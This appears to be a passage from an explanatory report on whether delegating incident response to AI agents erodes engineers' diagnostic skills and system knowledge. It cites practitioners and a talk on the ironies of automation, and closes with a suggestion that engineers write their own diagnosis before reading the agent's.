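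Several practitioners argue that delegating incidents to agents will erode this knowledge. Great Circle (2026) describes an engineer who would notice a discrepancy because she had troubleshot the same service a week earlier, but would miss it if an agent had done that work. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, expects engineers to lose the easy incidents that keep them familiar with a system. InfoQ (2026) reports Uptime Labs' argument that automation leaves people with the hardest failures and less practice at handling them. On-call engineers at Kiro already review finished investigations instead of starting them.

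In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed applies to AI a 40-year-old observation that automation can make human operators more important while weakening the skills they need to intervene. Reed draws on stories of real incidents, and over-reliance on AI can double recovery times, according to the talk's summary. Palcuie also warned that engineers' skills may atrophy, according to daily.dev.

None of these arguments and anecdotes compares how well engineers diagnose faults before and after they start delegating. The loss is plausible because people generally get worse at what they stop practising. But agents could preserve some knowledge. The Kiro team keeps a searchable archive of past investigations, and an engineer who reads a well-documented one may learn about a part of the system she has never worked on.

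An engineer would probably learn more by writing down her own diagnosis before opening the agent's. If the two differ, she has found something to test, and if she can't write one, she isn't yet in a position to approve the agent's. This takes time the agent was supposed to save, so a team may want to do this only for incidents where nobody is waiting for the system to recover.
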